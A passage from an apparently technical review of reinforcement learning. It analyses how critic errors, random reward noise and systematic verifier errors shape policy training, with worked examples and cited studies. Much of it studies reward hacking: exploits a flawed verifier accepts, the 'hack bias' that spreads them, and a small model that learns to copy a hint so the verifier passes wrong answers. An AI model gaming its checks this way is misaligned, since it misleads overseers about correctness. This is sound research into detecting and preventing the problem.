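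Their algorithm, TD3, gives it time to do so. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, updates the target networks slowly, adds a little noise to the target actions, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Using the lower estimate contributed most. Without it, the average final return fell from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 3,305 to 1,837 on a one-legged hopper, though it rose slightly on a third robot. Removing the delay had smaller and more mixed effects, although a delay of two updates is a weak test of the idea. None of this protects against a wrong reward, because both critics learn from the same rewards and will both learn the exploit's inflated value.

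### Wrong targets and thin coverage

Kumar and colleagues studied a failure that more training alone doesn't fix. Their simplest example is a tree with seven states. Every episode starts at the root and ends at one of four leaves, the only states that give a reward. The root's estimate depends on the estimates below it, so if a leaf's estimate is 0.5 too high and the policy heads for that leaf, the root converges to a value that is also too high. More updates at the root only fit the wrong target more closely. Data that could correct the leaf arrive rarely, because the policy visits each leaf less often than the root. A neural network makes this worse, since an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

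They proved that in one family of such problems, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when the critic can represent the correct values almost perfectly. They also ran small experiments that gave the learner every possible transition, to rule out poor exploration as a cause. During long stretches of training, the critic's error tended to increase in the states the policy visited most. Without bootstrapping, more visits were associated with falling error until the estimates converged. On-policy data sometimes led to a stable but poor solution, while replay buffers more often led to instability.

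Kumar and colleagues' remedy, DisCor, estimates how wrong each training target is and gives more weight to transitions with reliable targets. On a set of robotic manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic, a standard method. Their analysis covered Q-learning, which bootstraps at every step. A critic that trains on complete returns (λ = 1) doesn't inherit errors from other estimates, but it still needs data from the states in question. A fixed dataset may lack those data, as a later section explains.

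### Critics in language-model training

Most language-model training gives a single reward at the end of a response, so small errors can't accumulate from step to step as they did in the lagoon. Errors in the critic can still do a lot of damage. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces one case in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems through long written reasoning. Soon after PPO training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short responses.

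Yuan and colleagues blamed the critic's starting point. Following common practice, they had initialised it from a reward model, which learns to score complete responses and gives lower scores to unfinished ones. Its estimates therefore rose as a response went on, and each step had a positive temporal-difference error before any reward arrived. If the estimate rises by 0.01 per token, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the last token gets a spurious advantage of about 0.01 and a token far from the end gets about 0.2. They said this bias towards early tokens pushed the model to write less.

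In this case the actor changed before the critic could adjust. Bootstrapping also slowed the critic's learning, because with λ = 0.95 a token 100 positions before the end receives only about 0.6% of the final reward directly. Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic alone on responses from a fixed policy, then used λ = 1 for the critic during the main run, and the collapse disappeared. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, their method reached 41.9% accuracy, against 5.6% for ordinary PPO and 35.8% for GRPO, which has no critic.

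Training on complete returns leaves a subtler error. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the chance of success at many points within a response by generating several continuations from each. The chance often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat. Part of the explanation is that every token in a response has the same training target R, the final reward. The average squared error then splits into two terms:

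(average estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates within the response

The second term penalises any variation within a response. With unlimited data, the average loss would still be lowest at the correct values, so the difficulty comes from learning with limited samples. Training the critic on only three well-separated points per response cut its error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. *TPPO* (2026) also reports lower error throughout the response with a critic that models how the value changes along it. With a flat critic, PPO reinforces every token in an accepted response by a similar amount, much as GRPO does. If the verifier has accepted an exploit, PPO also reinforces the ordinary text around it.

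In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic during ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, froze it, and then used its estimate at the end of each response as the only reward. This turned the critic's errors into reward errors. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. This bias leaves the expected policy update unchanged when the critic is used as a baseline with λ = 1, but when the critic supplied the reward, the bias made the policy shorten its responses by 73% within 100 steps.

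After the researchers subtracted an estimate of the length bias, accuracy on 30 AIME problems peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a run with a real verifier. It then fell below that run's accuracy as the policy exploited the remaining bias. A third version converted the corrected score into a simple accept or reject. Training stayed stable, but the frozen critic accepted 0.5 to 1 percentage points more responses than the real verifier would have at the start, and 4.5 to 5.4 points more by step 300. Its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones had not measurably declined, but the policy had moved towards responses that the fixed threshold wrongly accepted. These results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the run with the 73% cut used somewhat different settings from the others. In another run, the real verifier scored a random half of the responses, and the gap in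 acceptance rates ended at 1.3 points.

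## Can random errors in the reward start the same loop?

The exploit in the running example takes over because the proxy scores it too high every time it appears. Suppose instead that the verifier normally scores both programs correctly (0.8 and zero), but a random fault unrelated to the program replaces one score in five with 1 minus that score, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2 and zero becomes 1.0. The exploit now occasionally gets a perfect score, and the update makes it more likely. But four times out of five the next exploit gets zero, and the policy loses what it gained. On average the honest action scores 0.68 and the exploit 0.2, so the honest action stays well ahead.

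This verifier gets 20% of its scores wrong. The proxy in the original example got only 1% wrong at the start but still ruined the policy.

### Why random errors mostly cancel

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a right response earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false negative rate. A wrong response earns FPR, the false positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

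Statisticians call J Youden's index. The baseline removes whatever the two averages have in common, so random errors multiply the expected advantages by J. A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a verifier with a negative J rewards wrong responses more than correct ones on average. In the example above J is 0.6, so the honest action's lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48.

Measured error rates give an idea of where real verifiers fall. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from Cai and colleagues for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, or a J of about 0.50. (Neither verifier's errors are likely to be purely random, so these values describe averages and don't guarantee how training will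 go.)

*Rate or Fate?* works out what J does to GRPO over time. Let p be the probability of a wrong response. Dividing by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, σ, gives right responses an expected advantage that exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The softmax adds its usual factors, and the result is

dp/dt = −(J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

up to a positive factor that depends on how many different kinds of right and wrong response there are. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the policy has no systematic direction. If J is below zero, wrong responses take over completely.

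As long as J is positive, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the paper's title. The paper estimates that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. That is exact for the plain gradient, and for GRPO it holds when half the responses are wrong and the two error rates are equal. Later in training, GRPO slows down by more than this. If both error rates are 25%, going from 50% wrong responses to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, reaching 1% takes 4.9 times as long, and reaching 0.1% takes 14 times as long. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as wrong responses become rare, and dividing by it enlarges the updates. Random rejections of right responses keep σ above 0.43 and remove that boost.

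The paper tested its prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python programming problems, using 8 responses per problem and flipping the test results at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 gradient steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
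|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noisy runs eventually catch up is only a prediction, because the noisy runs were still well behind when training stopped after two passes through the data.

Two details fit the theory less neatly. At J = 0.3, false negatives did less harm than false positives. The paper presents this as support for its formulas for late training, but those formulas point the other way: without false negatives, wrong responses disappear in proportion to 1/t², and with them only in proportion to 1/t. The full equation does better, because this model was nowhere near the end of learning. At 12.8% accuracy, a verifier that makes only false negatives accepts very few responses,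 so σ is small and the updates are large. For very large groups, the predicted speed is 2.3 times that of the verifier with only false positives. With groups of 8 the ratio drops to about 1.25, because some 73% of the groups would contain no accepted response at all. (This treats every problem as equally hard.)

The other puzzle is that the model lost nearly all its performance at J = −0.1, where the equation predicts a slow decline. The paper suggests that responses grew too long as the model got worse, and that the software gave cut-off responses a reward of zero whether or not they were heading for a right answer. If so, the errors were no longer random and the effective J was below −0.1.

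### How much noise models tolerate in practice

Training still worked at even higher error rates in some experiments. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards in mathematics training, and Qwen2.5-7B still learned quickly. Gupta and Joshi report that the flips applied to whole questions, that the algorithm was PPO, and that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50% flips the model learned nothing, as expected when J = 0.

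Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye ran a more controlled test in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), using MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 problems and evaluated it on 90 others with error-free test results. The reward was the fraction of a problem's three tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, an error inverted every test result for every response in a group, and they redrew the errors each time a problem came up.

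With correct rewards, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that with errors in up to 20% of groups, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40% upwards. These are point estimates from three to six runs per setting, and the uncertainty is larger than the differences. At 20% errors, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A smaller check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, showed no loss at 30% errors.

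Plesner and colleagues found that inverting whole groups did less damage than inverting individual responses or individual test results at the same error rate. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it but leaves the sizes alone, so with error probability e the expected advantages are 1 − 2e times the correct ones. At 10% errors, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, to 0.864 when they inverted all the results for single responses, and to 0.854 when they inverted single test results. GLM4 9B, another open model, showed the same pattern, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

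Dividing by the standard deviation is probably part of the reason. If a verifier that accepts or rejects scores a group of 8 wrong responses and an error flips every reward, the rewards are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If the error flips only one reward, that wrong response gets an advantage of about 2.6. Errors on individual responses therefore produce updates from groups that would otherwise have produced none. These updates cancel on average, but each one still changes the policy.

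Tolerance also varies a lot between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when only 30% of rewards were flipped. J was 0.4, so the equation predicts only slower learning. The noise may not be the only cause. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on MBPP with correct rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. That was a different task and algorithm, but a model that degrades even with correct rewards presumably tolerates less noise.

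The effect of random errors also depends on the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. These runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and none of the usual clipping of updates. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The penalty helps explain why some of the loss might be permanent. *Rate or Fate?* shows that with such a penalty the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model, and that noise weakens only the pull of the reward. More training would then not close the gap.

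In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training on noisy rewards without correction lowered final accuracy and damaged other abilities. The survey reports that Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. Some of the reward errors in that study depended on the answer's format, so random noise can't have caused all of the decline.

The equation for p averages over everything the policy might sample, so it includes the signal but not the scatter around it, which may matter in all these cases. When J falls from 1 to 0.4, the signal shrinks to 40% of its size while the scatter stays about the same, so telling a good response from a bad one takes roughly 1/J², or six, times as many samples. At J = 0.2, it takes 25 times as many. A learner that updates before collecting enough samples is partly following chance.

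### When a lucky start becomes permanent

Policy gradients can magnify a chance lead in probability even when the reward has no errors. If two kinds of correct response earn the same reward, the plain gradient reinforces the more likely kind faster, so its lead grows. *Rate or Fate?* proves that the correct response with the highest starting probability eventually gets all the probability, while the wrong responses become more evenly spread as their total probability shrinks.

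For example, suppose a policy starts with 50% of its probability on a wrong response and 30% and 20% on two right ones. By the time the wrong response falls to 1%, the leading right response has about 83% of the probability on right responses, up from 60%. Random errors don't change the 83% figure as long as J is positive, because they slow the wrong response's decline and the concentration on one right response equally.

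Which response starts ahead, or gets ahead early, can depend on luck. A group of G responses gives only a rough estimate of the average update, with an error proportional to 1/√G. *Rate or Fate?* compares this random error to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a small population even if it offers no advantage.

Chung and colleagues showed that luck can also determine whether a learner comes to prefer a good action or a bad one. In their simplest example, one action always earns 1 and the other always earns zero, so the reward has no errors. The learner follows the natural gradient, takes one sample at a time, and uses a baseline of −1. Both rewards are above the baseline, so each update makes the action it just sampled more likely, even if that action earned zero. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour.

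Let p now be the probability of the better action. Sampling the better action raises its logit relative to the worse action's by 2α/p, where α is the step size. Sampling the worse action lowers this difference by α/(1 − p). Weighting each change by its probability gives an average change of 2α − α = α, so the average update favours the better action at every step. Yet when Chung and colleagues ran this learner 100 times for 200 steps, it settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs as they increased the step size.

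For example, take a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts by choosing each action half the time. If the first sample is the worse action, the better action's probability drops to 27%. A second such sample brings it to 16% and a third to 9%. The average change stays positive because a rare sample of the better action triggers a very large correction, but about 24% of runs never draw one.

Any baseline between 0 and 1 solves the two-action problem, because sampling the bad action then makes it less likely and sampling the good action makes it more likely. Choosing a baseline is harder with three actions. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a policy that starts with about 88% of its probability on the worst action and 0.6% on the best. The baseline that gives the least noisy updates, which is the standard recommendation, can fall below 0.7 here. Sampling the second-best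 action then reinforces it, and some runs got stuck on that action.

Chung and colleagues then shifted this minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5. Both shifts add the same variance, so the results should match if only the amount of noise matters. But all 15 plotted runs reached the best action with the higher baseline, while several ended on the second-best with the lower one. They also proved that, in this problem, any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best action with certainty, even though it makes the updates noisier than the minimum-variance baseline. The average reward, which practitioners usually choose as the baseline, also worked in their plotted runs, though slowly.

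The same effect explains why one agent in the four-room grid ended up reaching no goal. Its baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance value. Most early attempts at such a task fail, and a baseline that low reinforces them anyway. The agent's behaviour became nearly deterministic before it had found a good way to reach a goal. Raising the baseline by the same amount gave higher returns and kept the behaviour more varied.

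Chung and colleagues name on-policy sampling as a root cause because it creates a "vicious cycle" in which bad updates produce a worse policy, which then produces worse updates. The same feedback spreads an exploit, but here the reward doesn't favour the action the policy settles on. A run of luck pushes the policy towards that action, and the policy then stops collecting the samples that would correct the mistake. Sampling every action often enough breaks the cycle, as a later section describes.

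### How quickly an update rule commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a test. Suppose the learner samples the same action at every step. Its probability approaches 1, and the probability of sampling anything else shrinks. The update rule's committal rate on that action is the largest κ for which the remaining probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of steps. Mei and colleagues proved that a learner can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1.

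A learner has a nonzero chance of sampling one action forever only if its probabilities of sampling anything else add up to a finite total over all steps. If the total is infinite, the learner will eventually sample another action. The threshold is at κ = 1 because the sum of 1/t^κ over all steps is finite when κ is greater than 1 and infinite when κ is 1 or less.

The natural gradient fails this test. With positive rewards and no baseline, each sample raises the action's logit by at least a fixed amount, so the chance of sampling anything else falls exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. The plain softmax gradient raises the logit by αr(1 − π(a)), which shrinks as the action becomes more likely. The probability of the other actions then falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the committal rate is exactly 1. The same factor that made the plain gradient slow to discover a rare action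 also prevents the probability of the alternatives from falling too quickly.

Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. Unless an update rule has outside information about which action is best, it can't both converge faster than 1/t and be certain of finding the best action. The theorem covers rules that never do worse by sampling the best action more often, and that commit to it no faster than to some other action. Certainty of eventually finding the best action is a weak guarantee in practice. When Chung and colleagues used a negative baseline, they saw the plain gradient stay near a bad policy for a long time, although it must eventually escape.

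It's less clear how far this applies to the methods people use on language models. Mei and colleagues regard PPO as a descendant of the natural gradient, and they argue that this makes its well-known sensitivity to the random seed unavoidable. But a single PPO step is closer to the plain gradient, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. GRPO passes the test trivially, because a group of identical responses with equal rewards produces no update. Passing isn't sufficient, though, since a rule that never changes the policy also passes. The theory also assumes that the learner sees each reward without error, so it covers randomness in the sampling but not in the reward.

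### Training on pure noise

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that a model can improve when trained on entirely random rewards. This is unexpected because such rewards make both J and the expected policy gradient zero. By Gupta and Joshi's account, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

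Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which limits how far a batch can move the policy in PPO and GRPO. Both algorithms stop rewarding further movement once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%. For a token with a probability of 1%, the limits are 0.8% and 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the lower limit is 72% and the upper one is 108%, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but a likely token can reach only the lower limit, so on balance likely tokens become more likely. Shao and colleagues argued that this strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. If that habit tends to produce right answers, accuracy rises even though the reward carries no information about which answers are right.

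Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that such gains come from shortcuts in the algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards and four update rules. Two of the rules, RLOO and REBEL, follow the true gradient closely. RLOO is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other responses as its baseline, and REBEL approximates the natural gradient. Both left accuracy flat under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, raising it in some runs and lowering it in others. GRPO did both, depending on the random seed.

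They also tried a problem with two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO came to favour whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such preference. The two groups therefore agree that the update rule can favour what the model already does. Oertell and colleagues blame clipping and normalisation together, but normalisation seems an unlikely cause when the rewards are pure noise. Every response in a group then has the same expected advantage, and the advantages sum to zero, so dividing by the standard deviation favours no response, whereas clipping can. But a steady bias towards existing behaviour doesn't easily explain why accuracy rose with one seed and fell with another. That looks more like random drift, perhaps with some bias as well.

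Gupta and Joshi describe two further explanations. Wu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2026) suspect that the model had been trained on the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues (*Exploration vs. Exploitation*, 2026) calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal. They also find gains in models outside the Qwen family and credit the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

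None of these explanations requires the random reward to teach the model anything about the task. The model already had the memorised answers and coding habits before training began. A policy with different habits could just as easily have got worse, and with J at zero, the reward would not have corrected the decline.

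## Which reward errors does training amplify, and which does it ignore?

Random errors mostly cancel because the learner can't make them more frequent. Systematic errors don't cancel, but many do little harm. If the proxy in the running example gave the exploit 0.7 instead of 1.0, the error would still be large, since the exploit's true reward is zero. But the honest action earns 0.8, so the policy's average proxy reward would start at 0.799 and the exploit's advantage would be −0.099. Training would make the exploit rarer from the first update, whereas with a reward of 1.0 the exploit takes over the policy.

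### Errors on low-scoring or unlikely responses

Shang and colleagues classified reward errors by what they do to the true reward during training. Their theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and the feature-based policy described earlier, known as a linear softmax policy. If φ(y) is the list of features of response y, their Proposition 1 gives the rate of change of its logit:

dz(y)/dt = π(y) A(y) |φ(y)|² + sum over other responses c of π(c) A(c) (φ(c) · φ(y))

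Here A is the advantage under the proxy reward, and the dot product φ(c) · φ(y) is large and positive when the two responses have similar features. Training with exact gradients never lowers the policy's average proxy reward. A response that scores below the initial average therefore stays below average, and the first term pushes its logit down for the whole run. Shang and colleagues call an error on such a response benign, unless it is the best response and the proxy has underrated it.

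The second term allows exceptions. Suppose a policy writes honest programs 98% of the time (average reward 0.8), prints all the expected outputs 1% of the time (reward 1.0), and prints all but a few of them 1% of the time (reward 0.7). The average reward is 0.801, so the incomplete exploit is below average and its own term is −0.001. If its features overlap with the complete exploit's by 0.8, the complete exploit adds about +0.0016. The incomplete exploit therefore becomes more likely, even though its own samples push its probability down.

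Whether an error is benign also depends on the model. A faulty test suite that is harmless for a strong model can harm a weaker one. If the weaker model's honest programs averaged only 0.3, an exploit worth 0.7 would be far above average.

Proposition 2 is about errors on unlikely responses. Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward only on a set of responses Z. One policy trains on the proxy and another on the true reward, from the same starting point, for a time T. The probabilities they give to any group of responses never differ by more than ε if the starting probability of Z is at most

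2ε / (Δ exp(10 B² T))

where Δ is the largest reward error in Z and B is the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector. This is a very cautious bound. With a separate logit for each response (B = 1), an error of 1 and ε = 0.1, it allows Z a starting probability of about 9 in a million for T = 1 and 4 in 10 billion for T = 2. For an exploit that starts at 1%, the guarantee runs out at T = 0.3, and the exploit in the running example needs 270 units to reach 50%.

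Rare errors stay harmless for much longer than the bound suggests, but the plain gradient eventually amplifies them too, after about 25,000 units for an exploit that starts at 0.01%. The natural gradient and GRPO reinforce rare actions far more strongly, so the update rules people use in practice may not delay this amplification for long.

### When a wrong score helps

A reward error can speed up training. In Mei and colleagues' three-action problem, the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to stop favoring the second-best action. If a faulty proxy gave that action the same reward as the worst one (0.1 instead of 0.9), its logit would no longer rise, and the best action would reach 50% probability in fewer than 200 iterations.

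Shang and colleagues proved a general version of this for a policy whose responses have unrelated features. They call a response mediocre if its true reward is above the policy's starting average but below the best response's. Let p be the best response's starting probability. Under certain conditions on the starting policy, training on the true reward takes a time at least proportional to p^(−14/13). If the proxy gives the mediocre response the lowest reward instead, training takes a time at most proportional to 1/p. The ratio of the two bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but p has to fall by 13 orders of magnitude for the ratio to grow tenfold. Actual slowdowns can be much larger, as in the example with 7,000 iterations.

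Rewarding a mediocre response can help or hurt training, depending on how similar it is to the best response. If the two have opposing features, reinforcing the mediocre response directly makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If their features are nearly the same, reinforcing the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one, and may even be necessary.

Swapping the roles of the proxy and the true reward in the theorem also gives a harmful error. As with the exploits discussed earlier, a poor response can stall the policy without earning the highest proxy reward, if its proxy reward is above average and it starts out more likely than the best response. A designer who only checked that the best response gets the highest proxy reward would miss this.

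Partial credit can produce such scores. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two instructions at once. An example of an instruction is starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When the model began much better at one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it began about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. But in some cases with unequal starts, the model learned both instructions quickly from partial credit and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward gives a model very little to learn from if it almost never follows both instructions.

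They also tested whether the theory helps choose a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the fraction of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. Their version also counts a comparison as correct if all the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average. They trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as Proposition 2 suggests, didn't consistently help. The theory seems to get the direction of some effects right but leaves most of the variation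 between reward models unexplained.

### When the exploit and the right answer earn the same reward

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted response a reward of 1, so an exploit that passes gets the same reward as a correct answer. Training shifts probability from rejected responses to both, and the remaining question is how much goes to each.

One answer comes from a common addition to the reward. Many training runs subtract a penalty equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty gives response y a probability proportional to

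π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. The exponential factor is the same for any two responses with the same reward, so the ratio between them stays exactly as it was. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compare this to a filter, which lets more of the accepted responses through without changing their mix.

For example, suppose the starting model gives the right answer 10% of the time, an exploit 30% of the time and rejected responses 60% of the time. With β = 0.5, the optimum is 21% right answers, 62% exploits and 17% rejected responses. The shares of right answers and exploits both roughly double, so three-quarters of accepted responses are still false positives. The natural gradient also preserves the ratio of exploits to right answers, because it raises both logits at the same rate.

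The plain gradient doesn't, because it favours the likelier of two equally rewarded responses, as the previous section showed. An accepted response has an advantage of 1 − V, where V is now the probability of acceptance, so its logit rises at π(1 − V). For two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the difference is

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

The ratio keeps changing until the policy no longer produces rejected responses. In the example, it changes at a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in the exploit's favour. If the right answer had started at 30% and the exploit at 10%, the ratio would change at the same rate in favour of the right answer. The table shows how both accepted responses change as the rejected ones disappear.

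| Rejected responses | Response that starts at 30% | Response that starts at 10% | Response that starts at 10%, if the ratio stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24.8% |

If the model initially gives the right answer more often than the exploit, training nearly removes the exploit, even though the verifier still accepts it every time. If the exploit is initially more common, the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 40% to 99% while right answers fall from 10% to 4%. A method that kept the ratio of right answers to exploits fixed would have raised right answers to almost 25%. So the same verifier error can lead to an exploit that fades, persists or becomes dominant, depending on the starting model and the update rule.

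GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies every update for a prompt by the same factor. In large groups, this changes how fast the policy moves from one row of the table to the next, but not the values in the table.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived general conditions for this kind of decline. They assume exact gradients and a fixed verifier with no false negatives. Let p be the probability of acceptance and q the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are false positives. The probability of a right answer is p(1 − q), and it changes at a rate of

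(1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt

The first term is the gain from growing acceptance, and the second is the loss from a growing hacked share. According to Proposition 3.1, a run has a period when reward rises and correctness falls if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

Right answers can therefore become more common even while the hacked share grows. In the table, when the exploit starts ahead, the hacked share rises from 75% to 82% as acceptance rises from 40% to 70%, but right answers still become more common because acceptance grows so quickly. Later, acceptance has little room left to grow. As it goes from 90% to 99%, the hacked share rises from 89% to 96% and right answers drop from 10% to 4%. An early evaluation could therefore show real progress, even with a perfect measure of correctness, in a run that ends with fewer right answers than it started with.

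Proposition 3.2 explains what makes the hacked share grow. For each group of responses, there is a direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of its total probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for right answers, s_H for false positives and s_N for rejected responses. The logarithm of the ratio of false positives to right answers changes at a rate of

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|²]

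The second term in the brackets, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. The reward gradient weights s_G and s_H by each group's share of accepted responses, so the update favors false positives more as they become more common.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when a change that favours right answers over rejected responses also favours false positives over right answers. When the term is negative, it counteracts hack bias and, if large enough, shrinks the hacked share.

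With one prompt, one response in each group and a separate logit for each response, the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q. Their sum is positive when q is above one half, which gives the rule that the more likely accepted response gains. For the policy with 30% exploits and 10% right answers, the sum is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Multiplying it by p(1 − p) = 0.24 gives the rate of 0.12 found earlier.

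When responses share parameters, the threshold can be different. Moya and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with eight prompts, in which right answers and false positives differed on average in a single feature. In their main setting, the leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at 4q, so the formula gives an initial threshold of a 25% hacked share. When the hacked share started at 10%, correctness and reward both improved. When it started at 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% correctness declined throughout.

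The outcome also depends on the rejected responses. In the same problem, right answers averaged −1 on the distinguishing feature and false positives averaged +1. If the rejected responses average +0.5, the leakage is −3 and the threshold rises to 75%. If they average −1.5, the leakage is +1 and the hacked share grows from any starting value, because moving away from the rejected responses also moves the model away from the right answers. Something similar could happen in real tasks, where a failed honest program often looks much like a successful one, so penalising the failures might make the whole honest approach less likely relative to a shortcut.

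Because the policy generates its own training data, hack bias creates a feedback loop in which a larger hacked share strengthens the pull towards false positives, and the stronger pull raises the share further. But the condition in Proposition 3.2 applies only to the current policy. The three directions shift with every update, so leakage can become negative enough to stop the growth. The factor p(1 − p) also shrinks as acceptance approaches 100%. With separate logits, the brackets depend on q alone, so a loop that starts will continue, but this isn't guaranteed in a neural network.

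Moya and colleagues also produced the decline in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose final two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying it earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% false positives and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. (A later section covers the correction they propose, which relies on audits of accepted responses.)

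The fine-tuning examples contained equal numbers of right answers and false positives, and with separate logits we would expect no drift from an even start. The model may not have reproduced that mixture exactly, but copying the hint probably also had an advantage because the same behavior works on every prompt, while applying the rules takes different steps each time.

### How other prompts push a wrong answer up or down

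Li and colleagues studied this advantage directly. Because prompts share the network's parameters, an update on one prompt also changes the answers to the others. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer on many prompts and the verifier accepts it on some of them. If every prompt has the same acceptance probability V, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. The effect of one prompt's update on another also scales with how often the model gives the wrong answer on the first prompt and how much the two prompts' gradients overlap.

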